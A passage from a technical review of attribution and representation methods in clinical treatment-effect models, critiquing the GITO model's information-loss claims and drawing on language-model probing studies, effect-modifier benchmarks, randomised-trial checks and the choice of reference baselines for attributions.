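The other two decisive variables are the carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (PaCO₂) and PEEP, the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath. The text gives no numbers for these two, but sMMD lost less than adversarial balancing on all seven variables.

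These differences are hard to interpret without the $R^2$ values behind them, which the text leaves out. A loss of 0.09 hardly matters if the decoder could originally reconstruct 95 per cent of a variable's variance, but it is most of the information if the decoder could reconstruct only 12 per cent. It is also unclear why PaO₂, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, is missing from what the paper calls the complete list of the model's variables, which includes oxygen pressure only for venous blood.

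Even with the encoder frozen, the result can still depend on the decoder's capacity, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it then depends only on the information in the representation. The decoder has 25 internal units and has to reconstruct more than 25 variables at once, so it may reconstruct one variable badly because its capacity is taken up by others. It also has a memory, so it can combine the representations of several hours, whereas the forecasting network in the paper's equations receives only the current one. Subtracting one encoder's $R^2$ from the other's removes some of this problem, because both encoders get the same kind of decoder.

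A more serious difficulty is that an encoder trained without balancing would have a loss of zero on every variable, because it would be compared with itself. A low loss is therefore a good result only if the method has also made the treated and untreated patients look alike. The paper does not quantify how well each method did this for the hospital patients. Its evidence of balance is a set of two-dimensional maps of simulated tumour patients. So sMMD may have kept more information about heart rate because it balanced the groups less.

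### Which variables are decisive, and who decided

Zhang and colleagues chose the seven decisive variables themselves. They describe these variables as directly involved in treatment decisions in intensive care, but they cite no guideline, survey of doctors or analysis of the hospital records to support the choice. They also don't report consulting the nine clinicians and medical students they recruited for another experiment about it.

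Five of the seven variables concern breathing, and the other two are heart rate and the coma score. The seven do not include blood pressure, the paper's main example of what adversarial balancing suppresses, and none of the reported losses is for blood pressure.

For a comparison with language models in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues compiled criteria from the clinical literature for deciding whether a patient can come off the ventilator. The criteria include pH and bicarbonate, which the information-loss experiment treats as general variables, but omit PEEP, which it treats as decisive. If the experiment had used these criteria, bicarbonate would have counted as decisive, and the largest gain would have been a success for adversarial balancing.

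The published figures don't favour the claim that sMMD preserves decisive variables *selectively*, which has to be tested by comparing them with the other variables. The two largest losses reported for sMMD are for heart rate and PaO₂, both decisive, while it lost almost nothing on glucose. Its largest reported advantage over adversarial balancing is also for glucose, at 0.10, twice the advantage for PaO₂. The best evidence for selectivity is that sMMD improved the reconstruction of respiratory rate, FiO₂ and the coma score, but the text doesn't give the size of these improvements. Zhang and colleagues also describe sMMD's losses as consistently near zero across the full set of variables. If that is right, sMMD preserves the variables fairly evenly rather than selectively, which may well be a good thing.

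For the patient with septic shock, only two of the seven decisive variables, heart rate and respiratory rate, were among the five highest attributions. This doesn't refute the claim, because one patient can't represent a cohort and the case concerned a forecast of blood pressure, for which vascular resistance may well matter more than the coma score. But the list of variables GITO retains differs from the list it displays, and neither can confirm the other.

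### From the representation to the bedside

A retained variable supports the conclusion a doctor might draw from the paper only if four things are true: the variable can be recovered from the representation, the forecasting network uses it, the attribution assigns it importance, and clinicians rely on it too. None of these guarantees the next, as a small invented model shows.

Suppose that the representation consists of three numbers, which are simply the patient's heart rate $h$, respiratory rate $r$ and PaO₂ $p$, each in standard deviations from the cohort average. The forecast of blood pressure in mmHg is

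$$\hat Y=78-2h+r+0\cdot p.$$

The patient has $h=2$, $r=1$ and $p=-2$, so the forecast is 75 mmHg. Integrated gradients with the average patient as the baseline gives raw scores of −4, +1 and 0. The displayed scores come from the softmax formula printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which the doctors on the ward watch heart rate and PaO₂ but not respiratory rate.

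| | Recoverable ($R^2$) | Change in forecast if set to average | Displayed score | Doctors rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 | +4 mmHg | 0.00 | yes |
| Respiratory rate | 1 | −1 mmHg | 0.73 | no |
| PaO₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | yes |

A decoder can recover all three variables perfectly, but none of them meets all three of the other conditions: influencing the forecast, getting credit for it, and being used by the doctors. PaO₂ has no influence on the forecast but gets over a quarter of the credit. Heart rate has the most influence, but its raw score is negative, so softmax reduces its credit to 0.00. Respiratory rate has some influence and gets most of the credit, but the doctors don't use it. If the software removed the signs before applying softmax, heart rate would get the most credit, at 0.94, but PaO₂ would still get 0.02.

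The opposite mistake is also possible, because a forecast can depend heavily on a variable that a decoder recovers badly. Suppose glucose is evenly spread between 4 and 14 mmol/L and the encoder keeps only whether it is above 13. The best reconstruction then has an $R^2$ of 0.27. If the unbalanced encoder kept the exact value, the experiment would show a drop of 0.73 in $R^2$. But if blood pressure depends on glucose only through that threshold, the encoder has kept all the information about glucose that is relevant to the forecast.

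A change in one variable's loss may also come from a change in how the encoder treats correlated variables. If an encoder discarded PaO₂ entirely but kept another variable whose correlation with PaO₂ is 0.7, a decoder could still reach an $R^2$ of 0.49 for PaO₂.

### What researchers learned from probing language models

Researchers who study language models ran into the same problem years ago. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property of a sentence from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not rely on it.

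Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, set up a case in which that conclusion had to be wrong. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of networks, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help the networks tell the answers apart. They then trained probes to detect tense in new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time:

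| Network | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent, average of states | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent, maximum of states | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

Both kinds of network had the same amount of training data. The probes could not succeed by memorising words, because the words that carried the tense differed between the probes' training and test sentences. The results were similar when the useless property was whether the subject was singular or plural, and when it was whether the object was. Making any of the three properties useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most three percentage points.

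Much of the surplus information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in the averaging network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, still above chance. In an artificial task, networks even encoded a property that was spread through the data as random noise. GITO has a more direct source of surplus information, because its encoder receives heart rate as an input. Some of the heart rate information will probably reach the representation unless training removes it.

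The result is limited as evidence about GITO because the networks were small language models of a kind that transformers have since largely replaced, and because tense could not have helped them, whereas heart rate may well help to predict blood pressure. It shows that recovering a variable from a model isn't enough to establish that the model uses it, but not that GITO leaves any particular variable unused.

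Defenders of probing have answered that probes should be simple. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe may infer features the network doesn't use. The review also covers control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels for the same inputs. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real property is due more to its own capacity to learn than to what the network encodes. GITO's decoder is recurrent rather than linear, and Zhang and colleagues report no control task.

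*Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes between a network's internal state carrying some information and the network being able to use it, and treats probing as a way to test both. A simple probe helps with the second test, because if it can read heart rate from the internal state, the forecasting network could in principle do so too. But the network may not use heart rate even if it can, just as the invented forecast above could easily have read PaO₂ but multiplied it by zero.

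More recent work remains cautious about what probing shows. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats probing as a measure of whether information is available, not of whether it has a causal role, and describes language models' internal states as rich and redundant compared with their output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use.

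GITO's accuracy figures give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Whatever extra information sMMD kept about PaO₂ and heart rate didn't improve the forecasts for the Boston patients, the population in which Zhang and colleagues measured information loss. The forecasting network may have ignored this information or obtained the same information from other variables.

Zhang and colleagues instead point to new populations, where sMMD did reduce the error, and propose that the retained variables explain the reduction. That is possible, since information that is redundant in Boston might be useful in Amsterdam. But sMMD's steadier training signal could have improved the forecasts by itself, so the lower error doesn't establish that retaining the variables helped.

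### An ablation that would test use

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the more direct approach of erasing a property from the representation and measuring how the network's output changes. Experiments on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, confirmed that a probe can recover a property well even when the predictions don't depend on it.

To apply this to GITO, a researcher would freeze the encoder and the forecasting network, then train a linear probe to predict heart rate from the representation $B$. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $w$ in the space of representations. Measuring $B$ from its average, one can remove the part that lies along this direction:

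$$B'=B-(w\cdot B)\,w.$$

Suppose $B=(2,1)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$. Then $w\cdot B=2$, and erasing heart rate leaves $B'=(0.8,-0.6)$. One forecasting network adds 4 mmHg to the forecast for each unit of the first number and subtracts 3 mmHg for each unit of the second. Its total contribution is 5 mmHg both before and after the erasure, so it doesn't use heart rate. Another network adds 3 mmHg for each unit of the first number and 4 mmHg for each unit of the second. The erasure reduces its contribution from 10 mmHg to zero, so this network uses heart rate. The probe is equally accurate in both cases because its accuracy depends only on the representation.

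With a real representation of a few dozen numbers, the researcher would have to repeat the erasure until no linear probe could recover heart rate. Removing anything from a representation can change a forecast, so the researcher would also have to compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The researcher would have to repeat the erasure at every forecast hour, because GITO re-encodes the patient's history for each hour and would otherwise reintroduce heart rate from the record.

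The claim about decisive variables would then be testable. If it is correct, erasing heart rate or PaO₂ should increase the forecast error more than erasing glucose or magnesium does. If the retained information explains the better results in Amsterdam, erasing it should also remove much of sMMD's advantage over adversarial balancing there.

Even this experiment would leave some doubt. FiO₂ and PaO₂ are related, so erasing one removes part of the other, and a change in the forecast might come from the part they share. The forecasting network is also nonlinear and might use traces of a variable that a linear probe misses. Replacing the variable in the patient's record before encoding would remove those traces, but could produce combinations of measurements that no patient has. If both methods gave the same result, it would be much more convincing.

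The researcher should record the change in each of GITO's four treatment forecasts separately, since a variable that changes all four equally doesn't affect the choice among treatments.

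## Variables that predict the outcome and variables that predict the treatment's effect

A prognostic variable affects the outcome in the same way whichever treatment the patient receives, while an effect modifier changes how much the treatment helps or harms. Hormone receptor status in breast cancer is an effect modifier. Some tumours have receptors for oestrogen or progesterone and grow in response to these hormones. Hormone therapy blocks this effect, so it can help patients whose tumours have the receptors but does little for others. Age might be only prognostic, raising a patient's risk of dying by the same amount with or without the therapy. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (Crabbé, Curth and colleagues, 2022) calls effect modifiers "predictive covariates" and notes that a variable can be prognostic, predictive, both or neither.

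The treatment effect is $\tau(x)=\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)$, where $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ are the expected outcomes with and without treatment for patients whose recorded variables have the values $x$. Whether a variable modifies the effect can depend on the scale, such as whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a drug halves everyone's risk of death, from 40 to 20 per cent in severely ill patients and from 10 to 5 per cent in mildly ill ones. Severity modifies the reduction in percentage points, which is 20 for severely ill patients and 5 for mildly ill ones, but not the ratio of the risks. An attribution of the effect therefore needs a stated scale, as does an attribution of a single forecast.

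The effect can also vary with a variable that has no influence on how the drug works. If receptor-positive tumours were more common in older patients, hormone therapy would help older patients more on average, even if age itself made no difference to the therapy. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) reserves the term "direct effect modifier" for variables that interact with the treatment, and distinguishes them from variables that the effect merely varies with. Attribution methods cannot make this distinction. If the hospital did not record receptor status, a good model would use age in its place, and a faithful attribution would assign importance to age.

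### Age and lactate in a small model

Let $a$ be a patient's age and $l$ their lactate, both in standard deviations from the average. Two invented formulas give the blood pressure in mmHg:

$$\mu_0=60-6a-2l,\qquad \mu_1=70-6a+l.$$

For a patient with $a=l=1$ and a baseline of zero for both variables, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree, because the formulas are linear:

| | Untreated | Treated | Effect of treatment |
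|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline patient | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Contribution of age | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Contribution of lactate | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| This patient | 52 | 65 | +13 |

Age contributes most to both forecasts but cancels out of the estimated treatment effect, as heart rate did in the vasopressor example. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug should therefore look at lactate.

Software that merges the two forecasts' attributions can easily hide this. Averaging the absolute scores gives age 6 and lactate 1.5, so age appears four times as important as lactate, even though, of the two, only lactate makes a difference to the decision. The software needs to subtract one forecast's scores from the other's with their signs intact.

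Subtraction gives the right answer here only because both formulas have the correct coefficient for age. Statistical models usually pull their coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise, and they pull harder when they have fewer patients to learn from. Suppose a hospital treated few patients, so that the model for treated patients learns only half of each true coefficient while the model for untreated patients learns 90 per cent:

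$$\hat\mu_0=60-5.4a-1.8l,\qquad \hat\mu_1=70-3a+0.5l,\qquad \hat\tau=10+2.4a+2.3l.$$

Age now has the highest attribution score for the estimated effect, at +2.4 against +2.3 for lactate. The attribution is faithful because the estimated effect does depend on age, but the model estimates the drug's effect incorrectly. Strongly prognostic variables are especially prone to this error, because the same percentage error in a larger coefficient leaves a larger error after the subtraction.

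A variable with a score of zero for the effect may still be essential to the model. Suppose doctors gave the drug mainly to older patients, so that treated patients averaged $a=1$ and untreated patients $a=0$, with $l=0$ in both groups. The average pressures would be 64 and 60, and a model without age would put the effect at 4 mmHg instead of 10. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) makes the same point with simulated data in which the true effect is $1+3M^2$ for an effect modifier $M$. A second variable influences both treatment and outcome, but it shifts the treated and untreated outcomes equally, so its score for the effect should be close to zero even though the model needs it to remove the confounding. The paper therefore proposes a separate attribution that divides the confounding bias among the variables.

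Interactions complicate the division further. If the true effect were $10+3l+2al$, the patient's effect would be 15 mmHg, and age would modify it only through lactate. *B-SLIM* (2026) models the treatment effect as a linear formula with such interactions and splits each variable's Shapley value into a main part and an interaction part. If age and lactate were uncorrelated, lactate would receive 3 for its main part and 1 for its half of the interaction, while age would receive 0 and 1. A doctor could see from the split scores that age changes this drug's effect only in patients whose lactate is unusual. The method is also Bayesian, so it gives the uncertainty of each score, which the usual displays leave out.

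### A benchmark with known effect modifiers

Nobody knows the complete list of effect modifiers for a real treatment, so Crabbé and colleagues built a test in which they chose them. They took the variables from real datasets and simulated the treatments and outcomes. In each run they drew three separate groups of variables at random. One group was prognostic and contributed equally to both potential outcomes. Another contributed only to the untreated outcome, and the last only to the treated outcome, so both of these groups consisted of effect modifiers:

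$$Y^0=\mu_{\text{prog}}+\omega\,\mu_{\text{pred0}}+\text{noise},\qquad Y^1=\mu_{\text{prog}}+\omega\,\mu_{\text{pred1}}+\text{noise}.$$

The number $\omega$ sets how strong the effect modifiers are relative to the prognostic variables. The prognostic term cancels in the difference, as age did above.

After training a model on 80 per cent of the records, Crabbé and colleagues attributed its estimated effect for patients in the remaining 20 per cent, mainly with integrated gradients. They then measured the share of the attribution that fell on true effect modifiers:

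$$\mathrm{Attr}_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{i\in M}|s_i(x)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}|s_i(x)|}.$$

$D$ is the set of test records, $M$ is the set of true effect modifiers and $s_i(x)$ is the score of variable $i$ for the effect in record $x$. The share is 1 if only true effect modifiers receive credit. For the small model with the shrunken coefficients, it is $2.3/(2.4+2.3)=0.49$. An analogous measure, $\mathrm{Attr}_{\text{prog}}$, is the share of credit that the prognostic variables wrongly receive.

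The four datasets differ in size and kind. Each of the three groups contained a fifth of the variables, rounded down, which gives the numbers in the last two columns:

| Dataset | Records | Variables | True effect modifiers | Share if credit were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 9,659 cancer patients | 100 gene activity levels | 40 | 0.40 |
| Twins | 11,400 American twin births | 39 facts about parents, pregnancy and birth | 14 | 0.36 |
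| News | 10,000 news items | 100 summaries of word counts | 40 | 0.40 |
| ACIC2016 | 2,200 patients from a study of pregnancy and birth | 55 | 22 | 0.40 |

The last column is needed to interpret the results, because a share of 0.4 is no better than giving every variable equal credit. News items have no medical treatment effects, but the simulation uses their word counts only to get realistic correlations among the variables.

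Crabbé and colleagues compared six ways of estimating the effect, which researchers call learners. All of them used neural networks of similar size.

| Learner | How it estimates the effect |
|---|---|
| S-learner | Trains one model with the treatment as an ordinary input, then subtracts its output with the treatment switched off from its output with it switched on |
| T-learner | Trains separate models on treated and untreated patients and subtracts their predictions |
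| TARNet | Trains a shared representation with a separate output network for each treatment group |
| CFRNet | Adds to TARNet a penalty for differences between the representations of treated and untreated patients |
| X-learner | Uses each group's model to fill in the missing outcomes of the other group, then trains models on the resulting differences |
| DR-learner | Combines outcome models with the probability of treatment to make a provisional effect for each patient, then trains a model on these |

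### What happened in the three experiments

The first experiment varied the strength of the effect modifiers, $\omega$, from 0.001 to 1. All relationships were linear, and each simulated patient had an even chance of treatment. When effect modifiers were weak, prognostic variables received more of the attribution for every learner, and the share for true effect modifiers rose as $\omega$ increased. This is discouraging for medicine, because researchers commonly assume that variables affect the outcome much more strongly than the benefit of a treatment.

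The S-learner had the lowest share of correct attribution on all four datasets, while the other learners performed similarly. But when the effect modifiers were weak, the S-learner had the smallest error in its estimated effects, and the T-learner had the largest. Crabbé and colleagues explain the S-learner's small error by its tendency to estimate effects close to zero, which are accurate when the true effects are also close to zero.

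A model can estimate a treatment's effect more accurately than another and still attribute it to the wrong variable. Suppose the true effect is $0.1m$, where $m$ is an effect modifier, and let $p$ be an unrelated prognostic variable. Both variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that estimates the effect as $0.01p$ has a root mean squared error of about 0.10 and puts all of its attribution on $p$. A model that estimates it as $0.3m$ has twice the error but puts all of its attribution on $m$. Choosing the model with the lower error would therefore select the one whose estimates are unrelated to the true effect.

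In the second experiment, Crabbé and colleagues kept the effect modifiers at full strength and gradually replaced the linear relationships with nonlinear ones drawn from a list of ten functions, such as the absolute value and the cosine. As the relationships became harder to learn, correct attribution fell for every learner, and more of the attribution went to prognostic variables. The S-learner remained the worst by about the same margin.

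The third experiment dealt with confounding. Crabbé and colleagues made the probability of treatment depend on a chosen quantity $z$, in standard deviations from its average:

$$P(\text{treated})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega_\pi z}}.$$

At a strength $\omega_\pi$ of 2, for example, the chance of treatment is 88 per cent for a patient whose $z$ is one standard deviation above the average and 12 per cent for a patient one standard deviation below. In one version, $z$ was the patient's expected benefit, as if the doctors knew who would respond. In another it was the prognostic part of the outcome, and in a third it was a variable that didn't affect the outcome.

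Attribution accuracy fell most when treatment depended on expected benefit. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that the variables that modify the treatment's effect then vary little within the treated group or within the untreated group, which makes it hard for a model to learn their influence.

Balancing made this much worse. CFRNet penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups, the same quantity that GITO estimates from random samples. On the News dataset, adding this penalty to TARNet could greatly reduce the share of correct attribution when treatment followed expected benefit. The groups in that version differ mainly in the effect modifiers, so making the groups look alike must remove information about those modifiers. In the other two versions, the penalty did not visibly change attribution, but it considerably increased the error of the estimated effects when treatment followed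 prognosis. On the remaining datasets, balancing could also harm performance when treatment followed either benefit or prognosis.

Intensive-care doctors presumably give vasopressors partly to the patients they expect to gain most from them, so hospital records probably contain some confounding of this harmful kind. We still can't predict from the experiment how much damage balancing would do there, because each simulated patient had one set of measurements and one treatment decision, whereas a patient in intensive care has new measurements every hour.

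### Finding the true drivers is not the same as being faithful

The benchmark compares an attribution with the variables that drive the simulated effect, not with what the trained model computes. An accurate attribution of a wrong model therefore scores badly, as in the example where the estimated effect was $10+2.4a+2.3l$. A program that ignored the model and always printed the true effect modifiers would score 1. The share depends on every step from data to explanation, so a low value doesn't show whether the learner or the attribution method is at fault.

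Crabbé and colleagues repeated the first two experiments with other attribution methods, which partly separates the two. Shapley values and integrated gradients gave nearly identical shares. Ablation, which replaces one variable at a time, scored slightly lower, and shuffling a variable's values among patients scored much lower. Shapley values, integrated gradients and ablation all ranked the learners in the same order, which suggests that the S-learner's poor result came from its estimates. But a higher share doesn't prove that one attribution method is more faithful than another, because if a trained model relies on a prognostic variable, a method that fails to detect this will score higher.

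Correlated variables cause a similar problem. A model trained on the cancer data may rely on a gene that is closely correlated with a true effect modifier. It could then estimate the effect well and still receive a lower score.

The benchmark's ranking of learners may also be specific to its set-up. Crabbé and colleagues tested only neural networks, and they suggest repeating the comparison with other kinds of model, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees). Either the S-learner or the T-learner could do better. In the S-learner's single model, the influence of age cancels exactly unless the model has learned an interaction between age and treatment, while the T-learner's two models make separate errors about age that don't cancel. But the single model may miss a real but weak interaction between lactate and treatment, because the treatment is only one input among dozens.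 Which problem is worse will depend on the data and the type of model, so there is no good reason to prefer either learner everywhere.

### Checks against randomised trials

Randomised trials offer a better test on real patients than hospital records, because chance decides who receives the treatment. Boyer and colleagues note that a model fitted to trial data still needs the methods of counterfactual prediction unless the trial took place in the target population, compared the same treatments, and had full adherence and no loss to follow-up. But even an imperfect trial fixes the probability of treatment, which makes some estimates of the effect far more trustworthy.

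Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, use this property to look for effect modifiers with a DR-learner. For each patient they compute a provisional effect

$$\psi=\frac{t-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,(y-\hat\mu_t)+\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0,$$

where $t$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, $\pi$ is the probability of treatment, $y$ is the observed outcome, and $\hat\mu_t$ is the predicted outcome under the treatment the patient received. They then relate $\psi$ to the patients' variables.

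The patient with $a=l=1$ shows why this works even if the outcome models are poor. The true expected pressures are 65 mmHg with the drug and 52 without it. If the models predict 60 and 52, the estimated effect is 8 mmHg instead of 13. In a trial with $\pi=0.5$, treated patients like this one have an average $\psi$ of $2\times(65-60)+8=18$, and untreated ones have an average of $-2\times(52-52)+8=8$. Half of these patients receive the drug, so the overall average is 13, the true effect. With hospital records, $\pi$ must also be estimated, and the correction can fail if both that estimate and the outcome models are wrong.

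The drawback is that $\psi$ is noisy. If one patient's pressure happens to be 15 mmHg higher than expected, $\psi$ changes by 30. Sechidis and colleagues warn that trials are usually large enough to establish an effect in the whole population but often too small for definitive statements about subgroups. Suppose a trial of the example drug has 400 patients, half with $l=0$ and half with $l=1$, and their pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg within each group. The standard error of the average effect is 1.5 mmHg, so the trial would easily detect an average effect of 11.5. The standard error of the difference between the two lactate groups' effects is 3 mmHg, as large as the difference itself. Reducing that standard error to 1 mmHg would take 3,600 patients.

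Testing more variables makes false discoveries more likely. If no variable modifies the treatment's effect, twenty independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent effect modifier. Attribution methods don't by themselves prevent this, because they divide up all the variation in the estimated effect, including variation due to chance.

Sechidis and colleagues respond by testing whether the effect varies at all, ranking the variables without a fixed cut-off, and having specialists from several fields assess the ranking alongside outside evidence and biological plausibility. They applied this approach to five pooled trials in psoriatic arthritis. It is reasonable to use plausibility this way to decide which variables deserve another trial, but a list that specialists have revised no longer reflects only the model's results. *Causal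 Stability Selection* (2026) has the stricter aim of limiting the expected number of false discoveries while keeping enough power to detect real effect modifiers. Like Crabbé and colleagues, it notes that a method can estimate the effect accurately without identifying which variables modify it.

*Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) analyses a blood pressure trial that randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. The intervention changed diastolic pressure after twelve months by an average of −1.00, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −3.48 to 1.40, so it may have had no average effect. The individual estimates nevertheless ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive. The analysis left out one variable at a time and measured how much these estimates changed, which pointed to factors related to health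 literacy, adherence and risky behaviour. These factors could plausibly make an intervention work better in some people than in others, but the ranking explains the variation in the model's estimates, and some of that variation may be noise. The paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

The most direct comparison with published trial results comes from the preprint *LIFT* (2024), which trained effect models on four large trials and attributed the estimated effects with Shapley values. It compared each ranking of variables with the ranking implied by the trial's own subgroup tests, where a smaller p-value meant a higher place:

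| Trial | Treatment | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CRASH-2 | tranexamic acid for bleeding after injury | 0.80 |
| SPRINT | intensive blood pressure control in patients without diabetes | 0.60 |
| IST-3 | a clot-dissolving drug for stroke | 0.54 |
| ACCORD | intensive blood pressure control in patients with diabetes | 0.05 |

The preprint describes the low value for ACCORD as expected, because that trial reported no significant effect modifiers. That is fair, but it makes the comparison hard to fail, because a high correlation counts as success and a low one as a sign that there was nothing to find. The subgroup tests also used the same patients as the models, so any chance pattern in a trial could appear in both rankings. *Generalized framework for identifying meaningful heterogenous treatment effects in observational studies* has the same limitation. Its separate method had also identified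 the three variables with the highest Shapley values, but both analyses used the same data.

More worryingly, the attributions changed substantially when the models in the four trials were retrained. Single networks that differed only in their random starting values gave attributions with an average cosine similarity of between 0.13 and 0.21, where 1 means the same pattern of scores and 0 means unrelated patterns. Averaging several networks raised the similarity to 0.6 between groups of ten and 0.8 between groups of twenty. Even if each attribution was faithful to its own network, a doctor who saw only one would have seen a pattern that depended more on that network's random starting values than on the drug.

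Evidence from different patients would be stronger, and the preprint offers one example. CRASH-2 tested tranexamic acid in hospital, but ambulance crews increasingly give it before the patient arrives. In a trauma centre's records of patients treated this way, age ranked among the most important variables by attribution, alongside time since injury, coma score and type of injury. PATCH, a randomised trial of prehospital use, also suggested that age matters. This is a real external check, but agreement on one variable could be a coincidence, and treatment was not randomised in the trauma centre's records.

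## How the choice of a reference patient changes the attribution

A variable's score depends on the reference patient even when the model and the patient on the ward stay the same. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points to a severity score for every beat per minute of heart rate, and a patient's heart rate is 110. The attribution is the weight times the distance from the baseline, $2\times(110-x')$:

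| Reference | Heart rate | Attribution | Question a doctor might have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensive-care patient | 85 | 50 | Why does this patient score higher than most patients here? |
| Healthy adult | 70 | 80 | How far has the fast heart rate moved this patient from a healthy score? |
| Average patient with sepsis | 110 | 0 | What sets this patient apart from others with sepsis? |

All three scores are faithful to the model. The zero is the easiest to misread. It means that this patient's heart rate equals the reference value, not that the model ignores heart rate. Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice of reference in the question "Compared to what?" and want studies to report that choice with their attributions.

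Software often uses zero as the default baseline, and the meaning of zero depends on how the programmer prepared the data. In beats per minute, a heart rate of zero is cardiac arrest, and the score would be 220. If the measurements have been rescaled to a mean of zero, as GITO's are, zero is the cohort average.

### Comparing a patient with a group

The reference can also be a group of patients. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, show that an interventional Shapley value is then the average of the scores against each member of the group. For a linear model, this equals the score against a patient with the group's average feature values, but for other models it may not.

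Suppose half the patients on a ward have a temperature of 35 °C and the other half 39 °C, and a model adds 0.1 to the predicted risk for each degree above or below 37 °C. For a patient at 39 °C, temperature gets a score of +0.2 when the reference is the ward's average of 37 °C, a healthy temperature that no patient on the ward has. The score is 0 when the reference is any actual patient, because the model adds the same risk at 35 °C and 39 °C.

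Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a neural network on an American health survey to predict death within 15 years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man by comparing him with two reference groups. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex received much of the credit. When they compared him with other older men, his sex received none, his age received less, and his physical activity received much more. They suggest that activity may matter more because it prolongs active life, particularly in older people. But that is a claim about the outcome, and the credit given to activity could have grown for other reasons. The older men may have been more or less active than the general population, or the network may have learned an interaction between age and activity.

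They recommend grouping reference patients by variables that patients cannot change, such as age and sex, so that more of the attribution goes to variables they can change. This makes sense for advising a patient but is a poor choice for an audit. If every reference patient is male, a man's sex gets a score of zero however heavily the model relies on it.

They checked the scores by resetting variables, in order of importance, to the average for older men. Scores computed against older men identified the influential variables better than scores computed against everyone. This was expected because the test used the same reference group as the better-performing scores, and it confirms only that those scores suit a comparison among older men.

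*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (Meyer, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar choice for a model that estimates biological age from six blood measurements and sex. It compares each person with healthy people of about the same age, so the attribution scores help to explain why someone seems older than their peers. This is more useful than learning why a 70-year-old seems older than a 30-year-old.

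### Comparing a patient with a healthy version of themselves

Healthy people differ from a patient in many ways unrelated to the disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose using a synthetic healthy version of the same patient as the baseline for integrated gradients. They tested the idea on medical images, where each pixel is a variable.

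Their most convincing argument against a baseline of zeros comes from manometry, which measures the pressure in the gullet as a patient swallows. In some disorders the normal pressure is missing. A baseline of zeros has no pressure either, so it matches the patient in the parts of the image that show the disease. Because there is almost no difference between patient and baseline there, integrated gradients gives those parts little or no credit. Nothing like blurred images or random noise appeared in the classifier's training data, so its sensitivities along the path from these baselines may be unreliable. Real images of other people avoid this problem at the start of the path, but the images along the way blend two people's anatomy and are implausible.

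Geiger and colleagues therefore want a baseline that gives the classifier almost no evidence of the disease, looks like a real image, and stays close to the patient's own image. They generate it in two ways:

- An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, turns the patient's image into a short list of numbers. An optimiser adjusts these numbers until the classifier is 99 per cent confident that the reconstructed image is healthy, or until 50 steps have passed.
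- A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, receives the patient's image with noise added and restores it as an image of the "healthy" class. This method doesn't consult the classifier.

The test images were 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, and 277 brain scans with tumours. Specialists had marked the diseased region in each image, or the dataset already included the markings. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the marked region, so lower is better. Two other measures of overlap with the markings gave broadly similar results.

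| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 random healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The healthy versions did best overall, although on chest X-rays the autoencoder was no better than simple blurring. Even with the best baselines, 60 to 85 per cent of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

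Geiger and colleagues tested whether a more realistic baseline gives better attributions. They trained a new classifier on scans of healthy brains, half of which had artificial tumours inserted. For each scan with a tumour, the original was the perfect baseline because it showed the same brain without the tumour. As they moved the baseline from the original scan through the generated versions to all zeros, the attributions gradually overlapped less with the tumour.

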